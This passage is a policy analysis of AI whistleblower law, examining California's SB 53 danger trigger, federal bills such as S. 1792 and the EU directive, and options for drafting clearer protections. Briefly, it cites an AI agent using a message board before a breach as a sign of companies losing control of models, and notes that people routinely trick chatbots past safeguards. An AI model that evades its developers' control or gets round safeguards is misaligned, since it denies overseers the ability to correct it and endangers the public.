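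Fame may distort the other results too. A dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower than the rate in the sample. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, probably because those who stay anonymous seldom become well known. Some of the findings are more reliable because they match research on less famous cases. For example, Beri and Baker cite an interview study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

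At least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, but all 30 reported anyway. The sample excludes people whose fear or doubt kept them silent, so both are probably more common among employees who know of a problem than among famous whistleblowers.

### Why an employee might say nothing

LawAI worries that SB 53's high, hard-to-calculate threshold will deter employees from reporting. An employee who misjudges it may find out in court that the law did not protect her.

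A rough calculation shows how this could affect the evaluator. Suppose losing her job would cost her $1 million in pay and equity, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her company will dismiss her if she reports. If she is 90 per cent sure that the law covers her report and that a court would make good the whole loss, the expected cost of reporting is $30,000. If uncertain wording leaves her only 50 per cent sure, the expected cost is $150,000, even though the danger and her evidence are the same.

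The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a charity for AI insiders, calls the result "false negatives" in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its commentary on the bill's first draft. The charity points out that something catastrophic may at first only "look odd". An employee who notices it early, when it is easiest to fix, is least able to estimate the damage. The draft's casualty threshold was twice the current one, but a researcher in December 2026 would have the same difficulty.

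LawAI gives another reason employees may stay silent. SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family, and in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in the AI industry. A researcher willing to risk her own career may therefore stay silent to protect her husband's.

LawAI predicts all this but does not measure it. Before 2026, California had no danger trigger for these employees, so SB 53 has probably not made a covered employee more reluctant to speak. LawAI argues that she will report less often than she would under a broader or clearer law such as New York's. That seems likely for someone who consults a lawyer first, but the wording of a statute can hardly deter an employee who has never read it.

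At least 12 of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act, and clearer wording would not change that either. In California that doubt is reasonable. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company creates a risk without breaking the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The evaluator could risk her career to report a lawful danger to the Attorney General, and the company could still release the model on schedule.

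Ganz and Koch go further and object to relying on employees for warnings at all. Under SB 53, they write, a company must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for its models, but does not have to disclose the details of a particular risk or act on it before harm occurs. This leaves a vaguely defined group of employees with the moral burden of warning about a concrete danger. These employees can get free legal and technical advice from charities, but Ganz and Koch think that a warning about mass casualties should not depend on charity or on someone's willingness to lose their livelihood. Outside evaluators have less to lose by answering honestly, but they may be bound by confidentiality agreements.

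This criticism is also relevant to the business groups' complaint, because if companies had to report serious dangers to the state themselves, less would depend on whether an employee had read the definition correctly.

### What AI company staff expect from the government

Survey evidence on whether AI company staff trust official channels is limited. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

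Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and a unanimous result is much stronger evidence in a large survey than in a small one. If 80 per cent of all staff lacked confidence, a random sample of ten would still be unanimous about 11 per cent of the time, while a sample of 50 would almost never be. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are also not a random sample, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey dates from 2025 or earlier, before SB 53's protections took effect.

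The result still deserves weight because it is consistent with LawAI's account of the Attorney General's limited powers. But it concerns trust in government and does not show whether employees know about their company's anonymous channel or would use it. A company could find that out with a short staff survey.

Some insiders are willing to talk, but not necessarily to the authorities. The sources for Axios' November 2026 article about unreleased models spoke to a reporter, although SB 53 does not protect such disclosures. Some of them may also have used the official channels. If they did not, the state has a problem that better definitions alone would not solve.

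### Reports made under SB 53

As of early December 2026, California had not published any figures on danger reports under SB 53. The law's first year would have produced little public information in any case, because the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

The Attorney General's first annual summary of these reports is due from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen. People on both sides may read too much into the number of reports it gives. Zero reports could mean that there were no serious dangers, that companies dealt with them internally, or that employees were too frightened or too unsure of the law to come forward. A high number could mean that the law is working or that it is attracting weak reports. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many reports the office investigated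 and how many of those it found credible, but the act does not clearly require the Attorney General to publish either figure.

The Office of Emergency Services must publish its own annual summary of critical safety incidents from the same date, and comparing the two might give a first hint of whether employees are staying silent about dangers. If companies reported several incidents and no employee had warned of any danger, it would be worth asking who had known beforehand. The comparison would be crude, since some incidents give no warning and many dangers never become incidents.

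The total number of reports is unlikely to be large. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that, even under a draft that covered every employee, only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people would be in a position to report a critical risk. If there were 2,000 such people and one in 50 went to the Attorney General each year, the office would receive 40 reports, fewer than the SEC receives on an average day. But a report about an AI model could take far longer to assess than a typical tip about a share price, so 40 might be too many for an office with little technical expertise.

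### How far the evidence carries over

The data from finance and workplace safety are most useful for understanding how employers and employees behave. Employees fear losing their jobs in much the same way at a bank and an AI company, though AI researchers may have more equity at stake and find new work more easily. Burdens of proof and settlements also work similarly across industries. So it is reasonable to expect that many retaliation claims under SB 53 will fail or settle, and that these outcomes will be weak evidence of whether the employees' warnings were sound.

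The evidence is much less useful for estimating how many warnings about AI will be unfounded. An SEC investigator can check a tip about false accounts against bank records, and an OSHA inspector can see whether a guardrail is missing. An evaluator's report about a model's biological weapons risk contains some checkable facts, such as test scores and logs, but it also contains a forecast of what someone might later do with the model.

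Nobody can judge such forecasts by waiting to see what happens. If 100 employees each correctly reported a separate 1-in-10,000 danger, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of the disasters occurred. Someone who judged the reports by whether the disasters happened would then class all 100 as unfounded, although every employee had been right about the risk. If all 100 had instead said nothing, there would most likely have been no disaster to reveal their silence.

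An assessor therefore has to judge a warning by the evidence the employee had when making it. She could repeat the evaluator's test, ask outside specialists whether the volunteers' plans would work, and check whether the safeguards fail as often as they appear to in the logs. These checks require people who understand the models. Ganz and Koch reported in November 2025 that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

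## Ways to draft a clearer protection

SB 53's danger trigger depends on an employee's prediction of a catastrophe. The most disputable part of that prediction is its probability, and the act sets no minimum for it. Legislators could replace the prediction with something easier to check, such as a broken promise or a failed safeguard. Or they could keep the prediction, explain it better, and limit the harm a mistaken report can do to a company.

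### Five ways to define a protected report

The table applies five options to the evaluator whose tests suggest that a model due for release in two weeks gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Her company has broken no rule. The last option changes only the standard of belief, so legislators would have to combine it with one of the others.

| Option | Does it protect the evaluator? | Who gains certainty | Reports it loses |
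|---|---|---|---|
| Violation trigger only | No | Mainly companies | Every danger that breaks no law |
| Violation trigger, plus a duty on companies to follow their own frameworks | Only if the release would breach a promise in the framework | Both sides, if the framework is precise | Dangers that the framework omits |
| List of reportable events or test results | Yes, if the list includes her kind of result | Both sides | Dangers that nobody thought to list |
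| Danger trigger with no casualty threshold | Probably, though the company can still dispute the probability | Employees, about the size of the harm | None that SB 53 protects |
| Good faith for internal reports, reasonable belief for external ones | Yes for a memo to her manager; outside the company she needs reasonable grounds | Employees who report internally | None that SB 53 protects |

The trade associations that opposed SB 53 effectively wanted the first option. Companies would not have to argue about probability, though they could still face employees who had made reasonable mistakes about the law. Its weakness is that law lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether its practices were legal, new services with slightly different technology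 had appeared. Lower courts at first found those lawful, and the Supreme Court reversed them only in 2005. Until then, an employee who wanted to report one of these services would have had to guess whether it was breaking the law.

California already has the second option for large frontier developers, but its value depends on what each company writes in its framework. If the evaluator's company has promised not to release any model that gives biology graduates substantial help with a weapon, she can report such a release as a violation. If it has promised only to "consider" test results before release, it keeps that promise once her manager reads them, and she has no violation to report. Precise promises therefore give staff more to report, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Legislators could counter this by requiring each framework to name the tests, the scores that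 matter and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

Having an auditor judge the framework would also strengthen the second option. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The draft defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is more open-ended than anything in SB 53, but a specialist with access to unredacted records would apply it, so less would depend on one employee's forecast.

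### Lists of events and test results

A list lets an employee report what she has seen without predicting what might follow. The same House draft defines three critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft; failure of the model's risk-mitigation measures; and loss of control of the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that none of them requires actual harm. Companies would have to report such incidents to a federal centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If her company didn't, an employee could then report that failure as a violation.

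A list like this would have helped the OpenAI employees who noticed an agent using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach. They could have argued that the company was losing control of its models without having to predict 50 casualties. But the list's second item is too broad as written. People constantly trick chatbots into ignoring safeguards, and each case arguably shows a failure of risk mitigation.

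Legislators could also list test results that qualify a report for protection. A statute might protect any report that volunteers using a model outperformed a comparison group by a stated margin on a weapons-planning task. An evaluator would need only her data to qualify, whatever her manager thought of the mistakes in the plans. But tests become outdated quickly, and a company could avoid a listed test or design an easier one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends mechanisms for updating thresholds and, where necessary, replacing the measure itself.

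Even an up-to-date list will miss some risks. LawAI describes a model that gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 53's list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, so an employee could not rely on that part of the definition, however many people might die. The AI Whistleblower Initiative gives the example of a model that causes enormous damage by mismanaging an electricity grid, and proposes a catch-all category for any sufficiently large risk.

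The law could protect every report of a listed event and apply the general danger test, as a catch-all, to everything else. The catch-all would bring back the forecasting that the list was meant to avoid, but only for unlisted dangers. Most employees who work with listed tests would then know whether their reports were protected. Companies could fairly object that some listed events would turn out to be trivial, and that they still couldn't punish anyone for reporting them.

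### Removing the casualty threshold

LawAI recommends protecting reports of any "substantial and specific" danger, as New York and Illinois do. Bullock and Arnold illustrate what this would add with a hypothetical case in which tests find that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds flimsy safeguards, misrepresents the tests in public and releases the model. Because the damage is far below SB 53's threshold, an employee could not use the law's danger trigger unless the attacks would also cause mass casualties, but she probably could if the threshold were removed.

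The evaluator would gain much less. A biological attack easily passes the casualty threshold, but her difficulty is that she puts its probability at 1 in 10,000. Bullock and Arnold expect that the "substantial and specific" wording would still exclude highly speculative future harms. Legislators could help her more by adding a sentence saying that a less likely danger can qualify if the harm would be graver. Companies would then know that they could not defeat a claim just by showing that a disaster was improbable, though both sides could still dispute how low a probability should qualify.

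For companies, the main argument for keeping a numerical threshold is that it excludes small dangers with some certainty. A much lower threshold would achieve most of this. If the law required a risk of death or serious injury, it would exclude a chatbot's rude remarks but include a model likely to help someone shut down a hospital.

### A different standard inside the company

The fifth option would protect employees from retaliation for any internal report made in good faith, instead of requiring reasonable cause as SB 53 now does. A safety researcher with a sincere but general fear of advanced AI could then raise it internally without risking his job. A report to the Attorney General would still need reasonable cause.

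The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants good faith to be enough for protection in every case, even if the risk turns out to be below the threshold. LawAI also suggests a good-faith standard, modeled on the Illinois statute. Companies have a stronger argument against this standard for outside reports, which may contain trade secrets and can start an investigation. An internal report may give them time to fix a problem, though a lower standard could make managers even more cautious about disciplining anyone who has filed one.

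### Safeguards that do not narrow the trigger

Legislators can protect companies by limiting where employees send reports rather than what they can report. LawAI suggests that, if developers worry about trade secrets, the law could protect reports of danger only when employees send them to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. Federal rail and road-transport statutes already direct agencies to set up a process for reports of security problems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative would also let the office consult outside technical experts. The drawback of a single designated channel is that an employee who distrusts it has no protected alternative.

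Trade secret law needs its own amendment. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to the government covers only suspected violations of law, so it does not clearly cover the evaluator's report. Extending whistleblower protection to reports of danger would not automatically solve this. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) protects "any lawful act" of providing information about a danger, and a company could argue that disclosing its secrets was not lawful. One sentence extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger would remove the doubt without letting anyone take secrets to a competitor.

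A duty to tell the employer first, which New York imposes with exceptions, gives the company a chance to correct either the danger or the employee's misunderstanding. For the evaluator, this would mean emailing her manager, which she has probably done already. But New York requires a "reasonable opportunity" to correct the problem, and she cannot tell whether five days is reasonable when release is two weeks away. A fixed period would be clearer, and so would exceptions that all depend on what the employee reasonably believes. Even then, some people will report nothing if they must first tell the manager they suspect.

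Many employers want the law to exclude knowingly false reports, as Colorado's bill did. The exclusion changes little in a law that requires reasonable belief, because someone who knows that a report is false does not believe it. It may still reassure companies, and honest employees would lose almost no protection. Punishing false reports is riskier, since a company could threaten an honest employee with prosecution.

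Official guidance could settle many doubts without changing the statute. It might explain that a controlled test like the evaluator's can reveal a specific danger even if nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, and that a general belief that the company is moving too fast does not identify such a danger. A court would not have to follow the guidance, but an employee who had relied on it would have good evidence that her belief was reasonable. Manuel Contreras had relied on an FAQ when he made the mistake about equal pay that a California court excused. Officials would have to say clearly that the examples were not a complete list, or employees with unusual concerns might conclude that the law did not protect them.

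Someone also has to answer questions that the examples do not cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative proposes an advisory service that would help employees judge the scale of a risk before they report it, and proposes protecting the consultation itself. An adviser might tell the evaluator which facts were missing from her report, or persuade her colleague that his fear was too general. The service could prevent some unfounded reports and encourage some well-founded ones.

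### The European Union's working model

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive combines several of these safeguards. It sets minimum standards that member states implement through national laws, so the details vary by country. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers.

The directive generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a confidential internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It encourages internal reporting but lets people go straight to a public authority, which must also keep their identity confidential. Disclosing a trade secret in a report is lawful if the reporter meets the directive's conditions. Member states must punish both people who knowingly report false information and employers who retaliate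 or obstruct reports. Reporters must have access to free, independent advice.

The directive also covers people whom SB 53 leaves out, including contractors and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation at work, which would help a researcher whose husband works for the same developer.

The directive's rule on public disclosure is its most unusual feature by American standards. A person who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit may go to the press without losing legal protection. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites the directive as a precedent for similar protection in California.

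Despite this breadth, the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, though a breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without literally breaking it. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which it defines without a casualty threshold.

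If the evaluator worked in Paris, she could report that her company was about to release a model without properly mitigating a biological risk. Her manager would reply that the risk was small and the safeguards adequate. They would have much the same argument as in California, but about whether the company had broken the law. A broad legal duty can turn most dangers into violations, but somebody still has to judge whether the company has done enough.

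The EU's AI Office runs a dedicated channel for reports about AI. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) states that two of its four authors advised on the channel's creation. An evaluator in San Francisco could use the channel to report a model sold in Europe, but California's SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports. If she told only the AI Office about a danger that broke no law, the state's protection for reports of danger would not cover her.

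### Three proposals in Congress

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with two more senators from each party. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons' office, presents the bill as a response to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage AI workers from going to the federal government. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 the two senators offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. They describe the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

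Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft on 4 June 2026. Most of its whistleblower section comes from S. 1792, but the draft omits the danger trigger.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Violation of federal law related to AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI | Violation of federal law related to AI; possibly danger, through a cross-reference |
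| Belief standard | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Covered persons | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal costs | Same |
| Contracts | Nobody can waive these rights by contract or be forced into arbitration first | Same |
| State law | Silent | Suspends state laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years |

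None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists no action on S. 1792 after its introduction. The defence amendment, number 6115, falls within a batch of more than 500 listed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June. The Senate routinely orders such amendments to "lie on the table", which means senators can call them up later. The House draft's sponsors released it to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

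S. 1792 and the House draft would reach far beyond frontier developers to almost any employer engaged in commerce, so a bank clerk could report that an AI lending system broke federal law. Under both bills, an employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days. The time limits for going to court run to years, but the procedures that the bills borrow from an aviation statute apparently allow only 90 days for the initial complaint, a deadline that an employee who read only the bill could easily miss.

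### The wording of the federal danger triggers

S. 1792 protects a report of danger only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete those words. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that courts would need years to define it. An employer could also cite even a superficial response as proof that it had responded appropriately.

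They overstate one part of the problem when they write that the whistleblower must establish both the danger and the poor response. The bill requires only a reasonable belief in both. The evaluator could support hers by pointing out that her manager had read her results and kept the release date. But someone who discovers a danger in the morning and tells her supervisor that afternoon cannot yet say that anyone has failed to respond, so the bill, read literally, protects her less if she reports promptly than if she waits.

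A company could argue that the phrase protects employers who are already dealing with a problem from having staff report it to the government. A short period for internal correction would serve that purpose more clearly, because an employee can count days more easily than she can judge whether a response is appropriate.

By contrast, an engineer may report a security lapse under the bill without predicting casualties. The bill covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. She can check, for example, whether a server holding model weights was open to the internet. Companies might reasonably complain that the phrase covers nearly every security flaw, including trivial ones.

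The House draft's wording is harder to interpret. Its definition of a violation includes only breaches of federal law, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the draft's protection the same way. But the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An evaluator could argue that the draft therefore protects reports of such dangers. Her employer would answer that those paragraphs apply only to federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, and that the drafters copied S. 1792 but removed its danger provision.

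She has a reasonable argument, since the cross-reference would do very little in a law about private employers if it covered only government staff. But nobody should have to settle that question before reporting a danger. Two or three lines saying whether the draft protects reports of danger would help employees and companies equally.

### Who should be able to report, and to whom

Advocates also want Congress to protect outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an independent testing organisation may have no contract of her own with the developer whose model she tests. They would cover anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. A written agreement is easy to verify, so this rule would be clearer than SB 53's test of whether an employee is "responsible" for a certain risk.

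Such definitions decided many cases under an earlier law. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress later amended the act to cover subsidiaries. Developers worry that wider coverage would give more people access to their secrets, but these evaluators already have access. Requiring them to report to a secure government office would address the worry more directly than leaving them unprotected.

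Public disclosure is more contentious. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when other channels have failed, when those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or when the employee reasonably believes that a serious danger is imminent. Their claim that direct disclosure to the public is unprecedented in the United States is too strong, because Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, won protection under federal law for warnings she gave to a newspaper. A private developer still has good reason to resist, because if an employee publishes details of a dangerous capability and the disclosure proves unnecessary, nobody can make those details secret again.

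### What retaliation should cost

S. 1792 doubles an employee's back pay but does not specify whether that includes equity. The omission matters at AI companies, where equity can be a large share of pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If the bill named equity, employers and employees would know what a dismissal might cost, without any change to which reports the law protects.

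They also propose a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A developer with revenue of $500 million could pay up to $5 million, compared with the $10,000 that section 1102.5 allows in California. Companies could object that the penalty is unrelated to the employee's loss, and that the threat of it would push them to settle weak claims. This objection is stronger when the trigger is unclear, because a company cannot easily estimate its chance of losing. Legislators who want large penalties therefore have another reason to write precise terms.

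### Whether federal law would displace state protections

S. 1792 does not mention state law. Congress can displace state law without saying so, but courts usually look for a conflict or a clear sign that Congress meant federal law to be the only law on the subject. An employer could obey both S. 1792 and a state whistleblower law by not retaliating, so the state protections would probably survive. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) says that any federal law should leave claims under other federal and state laws intact. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a sentence preserving such claims, which S. 1792 could copy.

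Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. Employees in California and New York can already use their states' general whistleblower laws when they make such reports. The change would matter more to an engineer in a state whose own law does not protect her if she reports that a developer has breached SB 53.

The House draft would displace much more. For three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development to include the evaluations and decisions that precede a model's release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this would probably most affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would replace many of their transparency duties, but not California's and Illinois's requirements that developers notify employees of their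 rights and provide an anonymous internal process.

In the draft, the sponsors justify this by saying that AI development is nationally important and needs uniform oversight. LawAI also sees value in a federal rule, since not every important developer will be in California. But industry, civil society and labour groups have opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader moratorium on state AI laws from another bill.

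The effect on whistleblowers would vary by state. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so Section 740 in New York, the Illinois Whistleblower Act and California's section 1102.5 would remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at greater risk of being displaced because it applies only to frontier developers. Its defenders could argue that it regulates how those companies treat their staff, not how they develop models, but a company could plausibly argue that the draft displaced it.

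If the company won that argument, the evaluator in California could lose her protection for reporting a danger that broke no law, unless a court accepted that the draft's cross-reference had created a federal protection. An evaluator doing the same job in Manhattan would still be protected.
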